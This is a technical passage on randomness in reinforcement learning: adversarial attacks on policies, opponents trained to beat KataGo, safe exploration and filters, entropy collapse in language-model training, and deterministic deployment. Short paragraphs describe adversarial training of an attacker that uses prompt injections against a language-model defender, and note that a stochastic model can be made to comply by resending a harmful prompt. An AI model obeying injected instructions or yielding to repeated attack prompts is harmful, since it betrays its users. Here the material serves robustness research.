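An attacker can still plan against a policy that acts randomly. If the policy is fixed, finding the worst attack is an MDP in which the attacker's action is the false observation, so a deterministic attack is enough. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise treats a victim with a stochastic policy as part of the attacker's environment. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) derives a formula that uses the log probabilities of the victim's actions to improve an attack step by step. An attacker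 with access to those probabilities does not need to know which action comes next.

Other defences train the agent against a simulated attacker. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) alternates between training the agent and training the attacker. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), the agent acts on falsified observations during training, but the algorithm computes its learning targets from the true states.

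### Robustness from an entropy bonus

An adversary might instead change the task. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that an agent trained to maximise reward plus entropy is also protected against the worst of a set of altered rewards. One of their examples has two actions that pay 2 and 1. The adversary may replace these payoffs r with others, r̃, as long as

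log Σₐ exp(r(a) − r̃(a)) ≤ ε

At ε = log 2, the smallest budget that permits the original payoffs, the adversary can lower one payoff only by raising the other. If the agent always takes the first action, the adversary can push its reward down to almost 1.31 by raising the second payoff, which the agent never collects. The entropy-trained policy is a softmax at temperature 1, which takes the first action 73% of the time. It earns 1.73 on the original payoffs and at least 1.62 on any permitted ones. Compared with always taking the first action, it earns 0.27 less on the original payoffs and 0.31 more in the worst case.

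The argument extends to altered transition probabilities, but under more conditions. The designer has to train on a pessimistic reward, which combines the logarithm of the original reward with a term for how random the next state is. Computing that term generally requires knowledge of the environment. The range of changes covered grows with the policy's entropy, and in the experiments only a large entropy bonus gave much robustness. Eysenbach and Levine add that this range differs from the ranges usually studied in robust control, so the guarantee may not hold for those. The guarantee also doesn't cover falsified observations.

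In one test, a simulated robot arm had to insert a peg in a hole, and the researchers searched for the most damaging shift of the hole. Agents trained with and without the entropy bonus both succeeded nearly every time when the shift was small. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres only the entropy-trained agent succeeded, and beyond that neither did. In another test, the agent had to push a puck to a goal past a barrier that was not there in training. The standard agent had learned a single route and almost always hit the barrier. The entropy-trained agent had learned many routes and often got around it, but if it were driving a vehicle, the runs in which it failed would be crashes.

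### Opponents trained against a frozen policy

Opponents that learn by playing against a copy of their victim are the hardest test of whether randomness protects a policy. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) introduced this method in games between simulated robots, where opponents reliably won after training for less than 3% as many steps as the victim. Wang and colleagues then used it on KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. Their opponent trained with about 14% of the computation KataGo had used, and won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The opponent loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo usually doesn't detect the danger until about a move before the capture.

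Opponents beat KataGo without needing to know its exact next move. KataGo is not deterministic, because it searches possible continuations and then draws its move at random, favouring the moves it has searched most. Wang and colleagues note that even an opponent who simulates the whole search can mispredict the result. One of the team, a Go expert, learned the method from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without help from a computer. The adversarial program and the expert both relied on KataGo misjudging one kind of position, which it did in most games, whichever moves it drew. Go does not in principle require mixed strategies, because the players take turns and both see the whole board, so a perfect player could publish every reply in advance without becoming easier to beat.

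It mattered more that the policy was fixed, because the opponent could practise against it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences, then trained new opponents against a frozen copy of each defended program.

| Defence | New opponent's win rate | Defender's search per move |
|---|---|---|
| extra training on positions from the known attack | 91% | 512 |
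| nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 512 |
| a different kind of neural network | 78% | 65,536 |

More search helped in some cases. The opponent in the second row won 4% of games when the defender searched 4,096 positions per move, but another opponent won 42% even when the same defender searched 65,536. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any one attack, but the defences failed because the attacker could train again afterwards.

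A policy can be fixed without being exploitable. The even mix in rock-paper-scissors never changes, and an opponent can't learn to beat it on average. KataGo was fixed too, but it also had a serious error, which its successors kept in slightly different forms. Other Go programs shared the error. The opponent trained only against KataGo won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, for example. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the victim while opponents are still learning. Opponents would then have no fixed policy to train against, but the policy in use would no longer be the one its engineers had tested.

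*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that noise-based defences work only against attackers who manipulate the environment, not against trained opponents. Retraining the victim helped until the attackers retrained too. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), a fixed policy for a cooperative cooking game scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with a partner trained to expose its weaknesses. Policies trained against such partners held up better in a second game.

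*GPT-Red* (2026) applies the idea to language models. It trains an attacker and a defender against each other. The attacker uses prompt injections, which are instructions planted in text that the defender reads. The defender got better almost steadily at resisting attacks kept out of its training. Successful attacks did not always work on other defenders, because the attacker had learned to tailor them to the model it was attacking.

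Randomness can even help an attacker who can retry. If a language model complies with a certain harmful prompt 1% of the time, an attacker who sends it 100 times will probably succeed at least once. A fully deterministic model that refuses the prompt once will refuse it every time, so the attacker has to find a different prompt.

### Secret draws and published probabilities

An opponent must not learn the next action in time to exploit it, but an overseer, such as a regulator or a safety team, usually needs to know which actions are possible and how likely each one is. A mixed strategy can meet both requirements, because disclosing the probabilities doesn't reveal which action will be drawn next. ARMOR's calculation assumes that the attacker knows the probabilities, so the police could show them to an inspector, and even a leak would not weaken the schedule.

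Publishing the probabilities can help the player who commits to them. In a small example game used by Pita and colleagues, the leader earns 2 if neither player can commit in advance. If the leader announces a fair coin toss between its two actions, it earns 3.5, because the announcement makes a different reply more attractive to the follower.

Disclosing a policy's probabilities is safe only if an opponent who knows them can't exploit them. The rock-heavy player loses an average of 0.25 a round once the opponent learns the weights, and the attack on KataGo relied on running its network to see its move probabilities. A designer who has not measured a policy's exploitability should therefore give its probabilities to the overseer in confidence. The overseer can also have the seed and the record of draws, to check that the agent followed the stated probabilities, but only after the actions are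 over, because anyone who holds the seed before then can predict the agent as easily as if it were deterministic.

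## Training with random actions while limiting harm

A trained policy often doesn't need random actions, but an agent still in training has to try actions with unknown results. Some will turn out badly, and on a real machine that can break something or hurt someone. The amount of harm depends on how the learning algorithm uses randomness and whether it accounts for the harm from its own random actions.

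### Learning from the policy's own draws

A stochastic policy learns by drawing an action, observing the return and making the action more likely if the return was good. The network's adjustable weights are θ, and the expected return is J(θ). The gradient ∇J is the direction of change in the weights that raises the expected return fastest. Kapoor (2018) derives this gradient in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

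1. The expected return is a sum over all possible runs of P(run) times the return, so its gradient is the sum of ∇P(run) times the return.
2. Since ∇P = P ∇log P, that sum is an average over runs, and the agent can estimate an average by sampling.
3. P(run) is a product of policy terms and environment terms, so its logarithm is a sum. The environment terms do not depend on θ, and their gradients are zero.

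The result is the score-function gradient, named after the statistical term for ∇log π:

∇J = E[Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) (Gₜ − b)]

Here Gₜ is the return from step t onwards and b is a baseline, usually an estimate of the expected return. The baseline does not change the average gradient estimate, because the action probabilities sum to 1 and so their gradients sum to zero, but it can greatly reduce noise.

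Suppose an agent chooses between actions worth 4 and 6, and p is the probability that it picks the better one. If the network adjusts only the better action's score, the gradient of log π is 1 − p when the agent draws that action and −p when it draws the other. At p = 0.5 with no baseline, multiplying the gradient by the action's value gives estimates of 3 and −2. Their average, 0.5, correctly raises the better action's score, but the −2 estimate, which occurs half the time, lowers it. Subtracting a baseline of 5 from the values makes both estimates 0.5.

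For any p, the average gradient is 2p(1 − p), which is about 0.02 at p = 0.99 and zero at p = 0 or 1. Learning therefore depends on the random draw, which makes the agent try both actions and provides the comparison from which it estimates the gradient. Once a policy always chooses the same action, this method can no longer change it, even if that action is the wrong one.

The formula does not contain the environment's probabilities, so the agent needs no model of its surroundings. This is convenient, but without a model the agent learns that an action is dangerous by taking it.

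### PPO and SAC

Gathering runs is slow, so engineers would like to update the policy several times on each batch. With the plain gradient this often leads to destructively large changes. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO to prevent them. Let wₜ be the new probability of an action divided by its probability when the agent took it, and let Aₜ be the action's advantage, an estimate of how much better it was than the policy's average. PPO maximises

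E[min(wₜAₜ, clip(wₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aₜ)]

With ε = 0.2, raising a good action's probability from 0.5 stops increasing the objective once the probability reaches 0.6. If the probability starts at 0.01, the increase stops at 0.012. The clip removes the incentive for larger changes but does not prevent them.

Schulman and colleagues compared versions of PPO on seven simulated robot tasks, training each version three times per task. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it. The negative score came mostly from one task, where the robot performed far worse after training without clipping than it had at the start. Clipping protects the policy from ruinous updates, but it doesn't make the actions sampled from the policy less dangerous.

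PPO can also include an entropy bonus, which adds a small multiple of the policy's entropy in each visited state and so delays the point at which the policy becomes certain. Schulman and colleagues left it out of the robot comparison. In soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm from 2018, entropy is part of the return itself:

maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ (rₜ + αH(π(·|sₜ)))]

The agent then also prefers states where it can later vary its actions without losing much reward. The weight α sets how much reward a unit of entropy is worth.

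When the objective is expected reward plus α times the policy's entropy, the best policy for a single decision is a softmax over action values with temperature α. Raising α therefore increases exploration but also makes bad actions more likely. For a dangerous action to be a million times less likely than a good one, the reward must make its value about 13.8α lower. Many implementations adjust α during training to keep entropy near a target, so a penalty that was large enough at the start may become too small if α rises.

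### Why deterministic policies need noise from outside

A deterministic policy draws nothing, so it needs another source for its gradient. Researchers had believed that no such gradient existed, or that finding it required a model of the environment, until Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, proved that

∇J = E[∇μ(s) ∇ₐQ(s, a) at a = μ(s)]

The first factor is how the action changes with the weights. The second is the slope of the action value, Q, which shows whether a slightly larger or smaller action would have been better. A second network, the critic, learns Q from experience, and training adjusts the policy network, or actor, so that its action moves in the direction that increases the critic's estimate of Q.

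Suppose an action a brings a return of −(a − 3)² and the policy now chooses 2. The slope there is 2, so the policy should raise its action. For a Gaussian policy centred on 2, the score-function gradient estimate is also 2 on average, whatever the standard deviation σ. But individual estimates vary more as σ shrinks. Without a baseline, their standard deviation is about 11 at σ = 0.1 and 100 at σ = 0.01. A good baseline removes most of this variation here, but in a random environment, noise in the returns still adds variation to the estimates that grows in proportion to 1/σ.

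Silver and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions, the stochastic policy gradient converges to the deterministic one as the policy's variance goes to zero. Estimating the deterministic gradient can take many fewer samples when an action has many components, because it averages only over states, while the stochastic gradient averages over both states and actions.

The saving depends on the critic having the slope right. If the agent always takes μ(s), its data contain one action per state, and one point does not determine a slope. Silver and colleagues therefore let a separate stochastic policy choose the actions during training, while the algorithm learns about the deterministic one. (They allow that a noisy environment may sometimes provide enough variety by itself.)

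Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, turned this into DDPG, which solved more than 20 simulated physics tasks:

1. The agent acts with a = μ(s) + noise and stores the state, action, reward and next state.
2. The algorithm takes a random batch of stored steps and moves the critic's Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, μ(s′)), using slowly updated copies of both networks to keep this target steady.
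3. It moves the actor's weights so that μ(s) climbs the critic's slope.

TD3, a 2018 successor to DDPG, trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because an actor trained to maximize a critic's estimate tends to find actions whose value the critic overestimates. It also updates the actor less often and adds a little clipped noise to μ(s′) when it computes the target. This noise affects only the target, so a TD3 agent still needs separate noise when it acts.

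Adding noise outside the policy has a practical advantage for safety. DDPG can learn from actions its own policy didn't choose, so an engineer can turn the noise down near people and up in an empty hall without changing the policy that the algorithm is trying to learn. An engineer can't do this with PPO, because its data have to come from the policy it is improving, or one very close to it.

### Smoother noise and larger drift

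The simplest noise is a fresh draw at every step. On a physical machine this makes the motors jerk back and forth, which wears the gears and often achieves little, since a heavy arm barely moves before the next draw cancels the last. Lillicrap and colleagues instead used an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which each noise value stays close to the one before and drifts back towards zero. In discrete steps it has the form

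nₜ₊₁ = ρnₜ + √(1 − ρ²) σzₜ

where ρ is the correlation between neighbouring steps and zₜ is a standard normal draw.

Another option is to add random numbers to the policy's weights once, before the run starts. The agent then follows a slightly altered deterministic policy until the run ends. If the situation changes little during the run, the effect is close to adding a fixed offset to each action.

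The table shows how each kind of noise changes a steering angle when the noise has a standard deviation of 1 degree. The last column adds up the noise over 100 steps, as a rough measure of how far it pushes the machine off course.

| Noise | Typical change between steps | Typical sum over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| fresh draw each step | 1.4 | 10 |
| correlated, ρ = 0.85 | 0.55 | 34 |
| fixed offset for the run | 0 | 100 |

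Smoother noise moves the machine further, so correlated noise explores well where inertia matters but is a poor choice for a car in a narrow lane. An engineer who wants smooth movement near an obstacle has to reduce σ to compensate.

An engineer can clip noise on the action to a known range, but cannot easily limit the effect of noise in the weights this way, because the same change of weights may move the action by half a degree in one state and 20 degrees in another. A bad draw also lasts for the whole run, so failures are concentrated in a few runs. However, the altered policy is a fixed function, so a team can test that exact policy in a simulator before using it on the machine.

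### Walking beside a cliff

Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning has a small example of an algorithm that doesn't account for the harm caused by its own exploration. An agent moves on a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. It starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right, and the ten cells between those corners are a cliff. Every step gives a reward of −1. Stepping into the cliff gives a reward of −100 and puts the agent back at the start.

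The shortest route runs along the edge and takes 13 steps, and each row further from the edge adds two. During training the agent is ε-greedy with ε = 0.1, so one time in ten it picks at random among the four moves. In each cell above the cliff it therefore steps off with probability 0.1 × 1/4 = 2.5%. The chance of at least one fall in ten such cells is

1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 22%

If the agent returns to the start after each fall, this gives about 0.29 falls per completed trip, for a penalty of 29. Taking two or four extra steps adds a much smaller penalty.

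Q-learning and SARSA both learn a table of action values, and they differ in one term. After moving from s to s′, they adjust Q(s, a) towards these targets:

- Q-learning: r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)
- SARSA: r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the move the agent actually makes next

Take γ = 1 and an edge cell where going right is worth −10, going up or left is worth −12, and stepping off is worth −113. Q-learning values the cell at −10, as if the agent would always choose well. SARSA uses whatever move comes next, which on average gives

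0.925 × (−10) + 0.05 × (−12) + 0.025 × (−113) ≈ −12.7

The difference of 2.7 recurs in every edge cell, and over ten cells the total outweighs the detour, so SARSA learns a route further up the grid. Q-learning learns the edge route, which is best for an agent that never slips, but its agent keeps falling off during training.

Neither algorithm is always the safer one. If the engineer switches off the random moves after training and the floor is not slippery, the Q-learning agent walks the edge in 13 steps and never falls. How far a SARSA agent keeps from the edge depends on how often it moved at random during training. Once ε drops below about 0.8%, the expected penalty for falling along the edge is smaller than the penalty for the two extra steps of the nearest detour, so a SARSA agent trained with steadily shrinking ε also learns to walk the edge. If the deployed machine then slips more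 often than ε at the end of training, the learned route is wrong for it.

Neural-network methods differ in the same way. PPO and SAC evaluate the policy with its randomness included, as SARSA does. DDPG, like Q-learning, leaves exploration noise out of its target, which it computes from μ(s′). It can therefore learn a path so close to an obstacle that exploration noise causes collisions. TD3 is somewhat closer to SARSA because it adds noise to the action in its target. This averages the action's value with those of nearby actions, which lowers the estimate for an action next to a steep drop in value.

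### Filters that block unsafe actions

An agent penalized for falling learns to avoid the edge, but only after it has fallen a number of times. If even one fall is unacceptable, the designer can put a safety filter between the policy and the environment.

When the agent chooses from a short list of actions, the usual filter is a mask, which sets the scores of forbidden actions to minus infinity before the softmax. Those actions then have a probability of exactly zero, and the permitted actions share all of the probability. On the grid, a mask would forbid "down" in the ten edge cells and "right" at the start. The agent could then explore without ever falling, so SARSA would no longer learn to avoid the edge. But someone has to know beforehand where the cliff is, which is part of what the agent was exploring to find out.

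For continuous actions, a common filter is projection, which replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, define an action as safe in a given state if some policy can still meet the safety constraints forever after it is taken. Their analysis assumes that the set of safe actions is convex, so that the nearest safe action is unique. The later section on proving properties of stochastic policies discusses how far such a filter supports a formal guarantee.

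Projection protects the machine but removes information from training. Suppose the safe steering range is −10 to 10 degrees. Proposals of 12 and 40 degrees both become 10, lead to the same next state and earn the same reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. How much it harms training depends on where the designer puts the projection filter.

If the filter is part of the environment, the critic learns values for the proposed actions. Proposals of 12 and 40 degrees have the same value because the filter changes both to 10, so an accurate critic is flat beyond 10 degrees and gives a deterministic policy no slope to follow. If the filter is part of the policy, the critic receives only safe actions, but the gradient has to pass through the projection, which has zero slope beyond 10 degrees. When the action has several components, only the part of the gradient that points straight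 out of the safe set is lost.

A stochastic policy can partly avoid the problem because it learns by comparing randomly drawn actions. With a mean of 12 degrees and σ = 2, about 16% of draws fall inside the safe range and show whether a smaller angle would be better, but with a mean of 40 degrees and the same σ, practically no draws fall in that range.

Markgraf and colleagues tested both designs on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and the energy management of a building. With TD3, the filter in the environment did clearly better on every task except the pendulum, where the two designs did about equally well. Several runs with the filter in the policy never converged. The researchers attribute the gap to errors in the trained critic. Because of these errors, the critic is seldom perfectly flat and leaves some slope to follow, whereas the zero slope of the projection is exact. For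 A2C, an algorithm with a stochastic policy and a critic that rates only states, the two designs produce identical updates.

The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the proposed action and the safe one. With a weight of 1, the penalty is 4 for the proposal of 12 degrees and 900 for the proposal of 40, so training again pushes the policy back towards the safe action. This penalty or similar extra terms improved TD3 with the filter in the policy on all four tasks. On each task, at least one of these improved versions matched or beat the penalised version of the other design, but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. For A2C, the extra terms helped on three tasks and slightly hurt performance on navigation, where the shortest path passes close to obstacles.

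A policy that trains harmlessly behind a filter may still be unsafe on its own. In one of Markgraf and colleagues' illustrations, a policy trained with the filter in the environment settled on an action outside the safe set because the filter corrected it every time. A team that removes such a filter after training, perhaps to save computing time, would deploy the uncorrected action. The team should therefore keep the filter, or count how often it intervenes and treat frequent interventions as a fault in the policy.

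### Loss of entropy in language models

During reinforcement learning, a language model explores by sampling different answers to the same question. Often, a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO, a relative of PPO, samples a group of answers and uses their average reward as the baseline. If every answer gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

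Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, observed that, without countermeasures, the entropy of the policy drops sharply early in training and performance then levels off. They fitted the relation between performance R and entropy H with

R = −a·e^H + b

where a and b are constants for the model and data. If H starts at 0.6 and falls to 0.1, the model has already made 87% of the gain that the formula allows, and when H reaches zero performance stops at b − a. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) describes a similar course, with a phase of quick gains and falling entropy followed by a plateau on which more than 99% of token probabilities change by less than 0.06 after an update.

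The fall in entropy comes from the gradient updates. Raising the score of an action that is already likely concentrates the distribution, while raising the score of a rare one spreads it out. Cui and colleagues show that entropy falls when probability and advantage are positively correlated. They usually are in a model that has already learned a good deal, since its likely tokens tend to be the right ones. Their two remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, restrict the updates of the few tokens where this link is strongest. In verl's *Recipe* (2025), the method's page in a training library, KL-Cov raises the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.6 to 40.6 for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 45.8 to 52.2 for one with 32 billion. When GRPO's entropy had levelled off, KL-Cov's was still more than ten times higher. The formula therefore describes runs without countermeasures,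 and other methods can achieve both higher entropy and higher scores.

The upper limit of PPO's clip holds back rare tokens that turned out well. With ε = 0.2, a token at 80% can rise to 96% before the clip removes the incentive to raise it further, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that removing the upper limit raised entropy and removing the lower limit reduced it. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, accordingly raises the upper limit on the probability ratio to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8.

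Some of the loss of entropy comes from rounding. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) point out that common training software rounds log probabilities to 16 bits before it computes the ratio wₜ. An error of 0.1 in the log probability, in either direction, turns a ratio of 1 into 1.105 or 0.905, which average slightly more than 1. Real errors are usually smaller, but they also bias the ratio upward, so updates reach the upper limit too early and the lower limit too late. After Petrenko and colleagues corrected this and switched to a more precise number format, entropy rose in a DAPO run where it had previously collapsed.

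They also measured how the loss of entropy affects later training. GRPO removed nearly 90% of a model's entropy. When they trained models on competition mathematics and then on AppWorld, a benchmark of multi-step tasks in simulated apps, the GRPO models learned the second task much less well than models that had kept their entropy. The same happened in the reverse order. A loss of exploration that hardly shows in the first task's scores can therefore limit what the model can learn next.

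For a single task, the evidence is more mixed. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, trained models of two sizes with six methods and found no stable relation between entropy and accuracy. They also grouped correct solutions by strategy and computed an effective number of strategies, which is four when four strategies are equally likely and falls towards one as a single strategy becomes dominant. The table below shows some of their results for the 7-billion-parameter model. The middle columns are for MATH500, a set of mathematics problems.

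| Training method | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 64 | Strategies kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 36.0% | 94.8% | 100% |
| GRPO | 71.8% | 93.0% | 89.6% |
| DAPO | 77.2% | 92.6% | 88.8% |
| EP-GRPO | 73.2% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| GTPO | 71.0% | 89.6% | 85.9% |

The untrained model could already solve nearly all the problems with enough attempts, and training mainly made it more likely to succeed on the first. GTPO drove entropy close to zero early on and still doubled the one-attempt score, but it lost the most strategies and the most problems over 64 attempts. Yu and colleagues trained each model only once, so differences of a point or two mean little. They also found that wrong answers generally have higher entropy than right ones, so some of the entropy lost in training is uncertainty not worth keeping.

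Falling entropy may therefore matter little to a user who needs one good answer, but it matters more to an engineer who wants the model to find new solutions. If a correct but unusual strategy has a probability of 5%, a group of eight answers contains it about a third of the time. At 0.1%, it appears in only 0.8% of groups, so training can rarely reinforce it. Lower entropy also makes oversight harder. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that a more severe entropy collapse goes with worse calibration, meaning that the model's confidence is a poorer guide to whether it is right. An overseer who checks only low-confidence answers would then miss more errors.

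Adding too much entropy can cause the opposite failure, in which the policy becomes so random that noise overwhelms the gradient (*Quantile Advantage Estimation*, 2025). A moderate bonus can help. In early experiments for the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), raising its weight from 0.001 to 0.005 prevented the collapse and improved test results. Petrenko and colleagues prefer a controller that compares entropy with its starting value after each round and raises or lowers it as needed.

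Even then, engineers should monitor more than entropy. In one of Yu and colleagues' runs with Clip-Cov, a method designed to preserve entropy, the model's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. The model had started to write up to the length limit without giving a final answer. Almost every attempt in a group then scored zero, so there was no difference in reward to learn from, and the model never recovered.

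## Turning the randomness off after training

Engineers often train a stochastic policy and then run it deterministically, a practice called deterministic deployment. Instead of sampling an action, a Gaussian policy outputs its mean, and a softmax policy takes its most probable action.

If a task is fully observed and the only goal is to maximise return, some deterministic policy is optimal, but always taking a trained stochastic policy's most probable action may not produce it. Suppose an agent whose training ended early takes an action worth 4 with probability 0.6 and an action worth 6 with probability 0.4. It earns 4.8 on average when it samples its actions, but only 4 when it always takes the more probable one.

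### Why engineers do it

According to Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, stochastic policies typically fall short of the reliability, safety and traceability that cars, industrial plants and robots require. A deterministic controller that passes a test will give the same command whenever it receives exactly the same input again. After an accident, an investigator can therefore recover the command by feeding the logged input to the network. Turning the randomness off also removes extreme draws. If a steering policy draws a command ten times a second with σ = 0.5 degrees, it strays more than 2 degrees from its mean about once every 26 minutes, even if the mean is always right.

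The safety benefit is the least certain of the three. Turning off random sampling prevents the harm that sampling causes but doesn't correct any errors in the policy's mean action. In Gross and Spieker's grid, the policy collided equally often with and without sampling.

In *Deploying a learned policy under "explore=False / True"*, a thread on the RLlib library's forum, klausk55 quotes a note from the library's settings that warns against turning exploration off. Policy gradient methods can find an optimal policy that is stochastic, and evaluation without exploration would not use it. One reply suggests checking σ, because if it is close to zero, the policy is almost the same with or without exploration. Another adds that with an entropy bonus, the agent optimises for randomness as well as reward. The warning therefore matters most in tasks that need random actions. In other tasks, much of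 the randomness in a finished policy may be left over from training.

### How far the return can move

Montenegro and colleagues describe the stochastic policy as a deterministic one plus white noise:

a = μ(s) + ε

The agent draws ε afresh at every step, from the same distribution in every state. The noise averages zero, and its mean squared length is at most dσ², where d is the number of components in the action. Let J_A be the expected return with the noise and J_D the expected return of the same policy without it. Then

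|J_D − J_A| ≤ L√d σ

where L measures how strongly the return reacts to changes in the actions. It depends on the task:

L = L_p R/(1 − γ)² + L_r/(1 − γ)

R is the largest absolute value of the reward. L_r is the most the reward can change per unit of change in the action, and L_p is the same for the logarithm of the next state's probability density.

The proof treats the noisy policy as a deterministic one whose action is shifted by εₜ at step t. Each shift changes the return by at most Lₜ times the length of εₜ. The average length of εₜ is at most σ√d, because an average length never exceeds the square root of the average squared length. Since the Lₜ add up to L, summing over the steps shows that the average change in return is at most Lσ√d.

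For example, suppose a robot arm has four motors, so √d = 2, with σ = 0.05, R = 1, L_r = 1 and L_p = 0.1. With this L_p, moving an action by one unit changes the density of any next state by at most about 10%.

| Discount factor | L | Largest possible gap | Full range of returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 1,100 | 110 | 200 |

In the longer task, the bound allows a gap of more than half the range. L contains 1/(1 − γ)² because an early change of action can alter everything that follows. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 1% of the range in this task would require a σ of about 0.0009. An engineer can use the theorem to see how the gap scales, but in long tasks the bound is rarely tight enough to certify a policy.

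Training with noise also maximises J_A, which differs slightly from the return of the deployed policy. Even if training finds the best parameters for the noisy policy, the deployed version may fall short of the best deterministic policy by up to 2L√d σ. The factor of two is there because adding noise to the best deterministic policy can lower its return by L√d σ, and removing noise from the trained policy can lower the return by the same amount again.

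A matching example shows that some loss is unavoidable. The task has one decision, with a reward that rises with slope L to a peak at action 0 and falls with slope L/2 on the other side. The noise is uniform. A noisy agent does best by aiming slightly to the gentle side, at σ/√3, because a draw on the steep side loses twice as much reward per unit of distance from the peak. With L = 1 and σ = 0.3, it aims at 0.17. It still aims there after the engineer removes the noise, and gets 0.087 less reward than it would at the peak. In general, the loss in such examples is at least 0.28L√d σ, so a better proof could improve the constant in the upper bound but not its dependence on σ. Similarly, the SARSA agent that walks well away from the cliff keeps a margin it no longer needs once its random moves stop.

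### The price of a smaller gap

Training with less noise narrows the gap but slows learning, because the gradient estimates become more variable. Montenegro and colleagues calculate how the number of samples needed grows as the permitted error ε (here a number, not the noise) shrinks.

| Noise during training | Samples grow as | Halving ε multiplies them by | Guaranteed distance from the best deterministic policy |
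|---|---|---|---|
| fixed σ | ε⁻³ | 8 | ε + β + 3L√d σ |
| σ shrinks with ε | ε⁻⁷ | 128 | ε + β |
| σ shrinks with ε, smooth task | ε⁻⁵ | 32 | ε + β |

To allow for local optima, the analysis assumes that any policy at which the gradient vanishes is within β of the best one. A task is smooth if the slopes of the reward and the log density, as functions of the action, do not change abruptly.

For a fixed noise level σ, the sample count also contains a factor of 1/σ⁴, or 1/σ² in a smooth task. Setting σ = ε/(6L√d) removes the last term in the first row but raises the exponent of 1/ε by four, or by two in a smooth task. The table omits logarithmic factors.

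The paper presents these results as proof that training can reach the best deterministic policy, and warns against using them as a method for choosing σ. The results also assume that σ stays fixed throughout a training run. Common implementations learn σ along with the other weights, so the known guarantees on how many samples training needs no longer apply. The bound on the gap still covers the finished policy if its σ is the same in every state.

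In experiments with three simulated robots (Swimmer, Hopper and HalfCheetah), the researchers tried noise variances from 0.01 to 100, with five runs each. The gap between the noisy and noise-free returns grew with the noise, as the theory predicts. But the best deterministic policies came from intermediate variances. When the noise was added to the actions, a variance of 1 worked best for Swimmer and 10 for the other two. An engineer who plans to switch the noise off should therefore not simply train with as little of it as possible.

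The same kind of bound holds for noise on the policy's weights, with the number of weights in place of d. Methods that add noise to the weights did better on Swimmer, where the policy has few weights and the runs are long, while methods that add noise to the actions did better on the other two robots.

### What happens to a cost budget

Removing the noise changes costs as well as returns. In their 2025 work on tasks with cost budgets, Montenegro and colleagues train on a combined objective in which each cost has a penalty weight λᵢ. They prove that switching off the noise changes this objective by at most

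(1 + Σλᵢ) L√d σ

where L is now the largest of the constants for the reward and the costs. If the penalty weights add up to 9, the possible change is ten times as large as for the reward alone.

Turning off the noise can raise or lower any single expected cost by at most L√d σ, which suggests training with a safety margin of that size. With the first set of numbers for the robot arm, the bound is 2, so a team with a budget of 5 would train the noisy policy to a budget of 3. The paper proposes a similar tightening to cover constraint violations that may remain after training.

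Its algorithm needs far fewer samples than the one by Rozada and colleagues. If σ and a regularisation weight ω both shrink in proportion to ε, the number of samples grows as ε⁻⁸, or as ε⁻⁶ under a stronger condition, compared with ε⁻¹⁸ for theirs. But the guarantee at those rates is incomplete, because the error bound contains a term proportional to σ/ω, which stays constant when σ and ω shrink together. This term arises because the penalty weights may grow as large as a multiple of 1/ω. The researchers also caution that so little noise may slow learning in practice.

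These bounds assume noise on a continuous action. A softmax policy under a budget can change much more abruptly, because it may need random sampling to stay within the budget. In the earlier choice between a risky action (reward 10, cost 1) and a safe one (reward 4, no cost), the best policy under a budget of 0.2 usually takes the safe action. Deterministic deployment therefore lowers the cost to 0 and the reward from 5.2 to 4. Under a budget of 0.6, the best policy takes the risky action 60% of the time and earns 7.6. The deterministic version always takes the risky action, which raises the reward to 10 but also raises the cost to 1, so a team that looked only at the reward would mistake a budget violation for an improvement.

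### When the mean is an action the policy never takes

Suppose an obstacle blocks all steering angles between −5 and 5 degrees, and the policy has two peaks, at −10 and 10 degrees, each with a standard deviation of 1 degree. A random draw hits the obstacle less than one time in a million. The mean of the two peaks is 0, so a version that outputs the mean drives into the obstacle every time.

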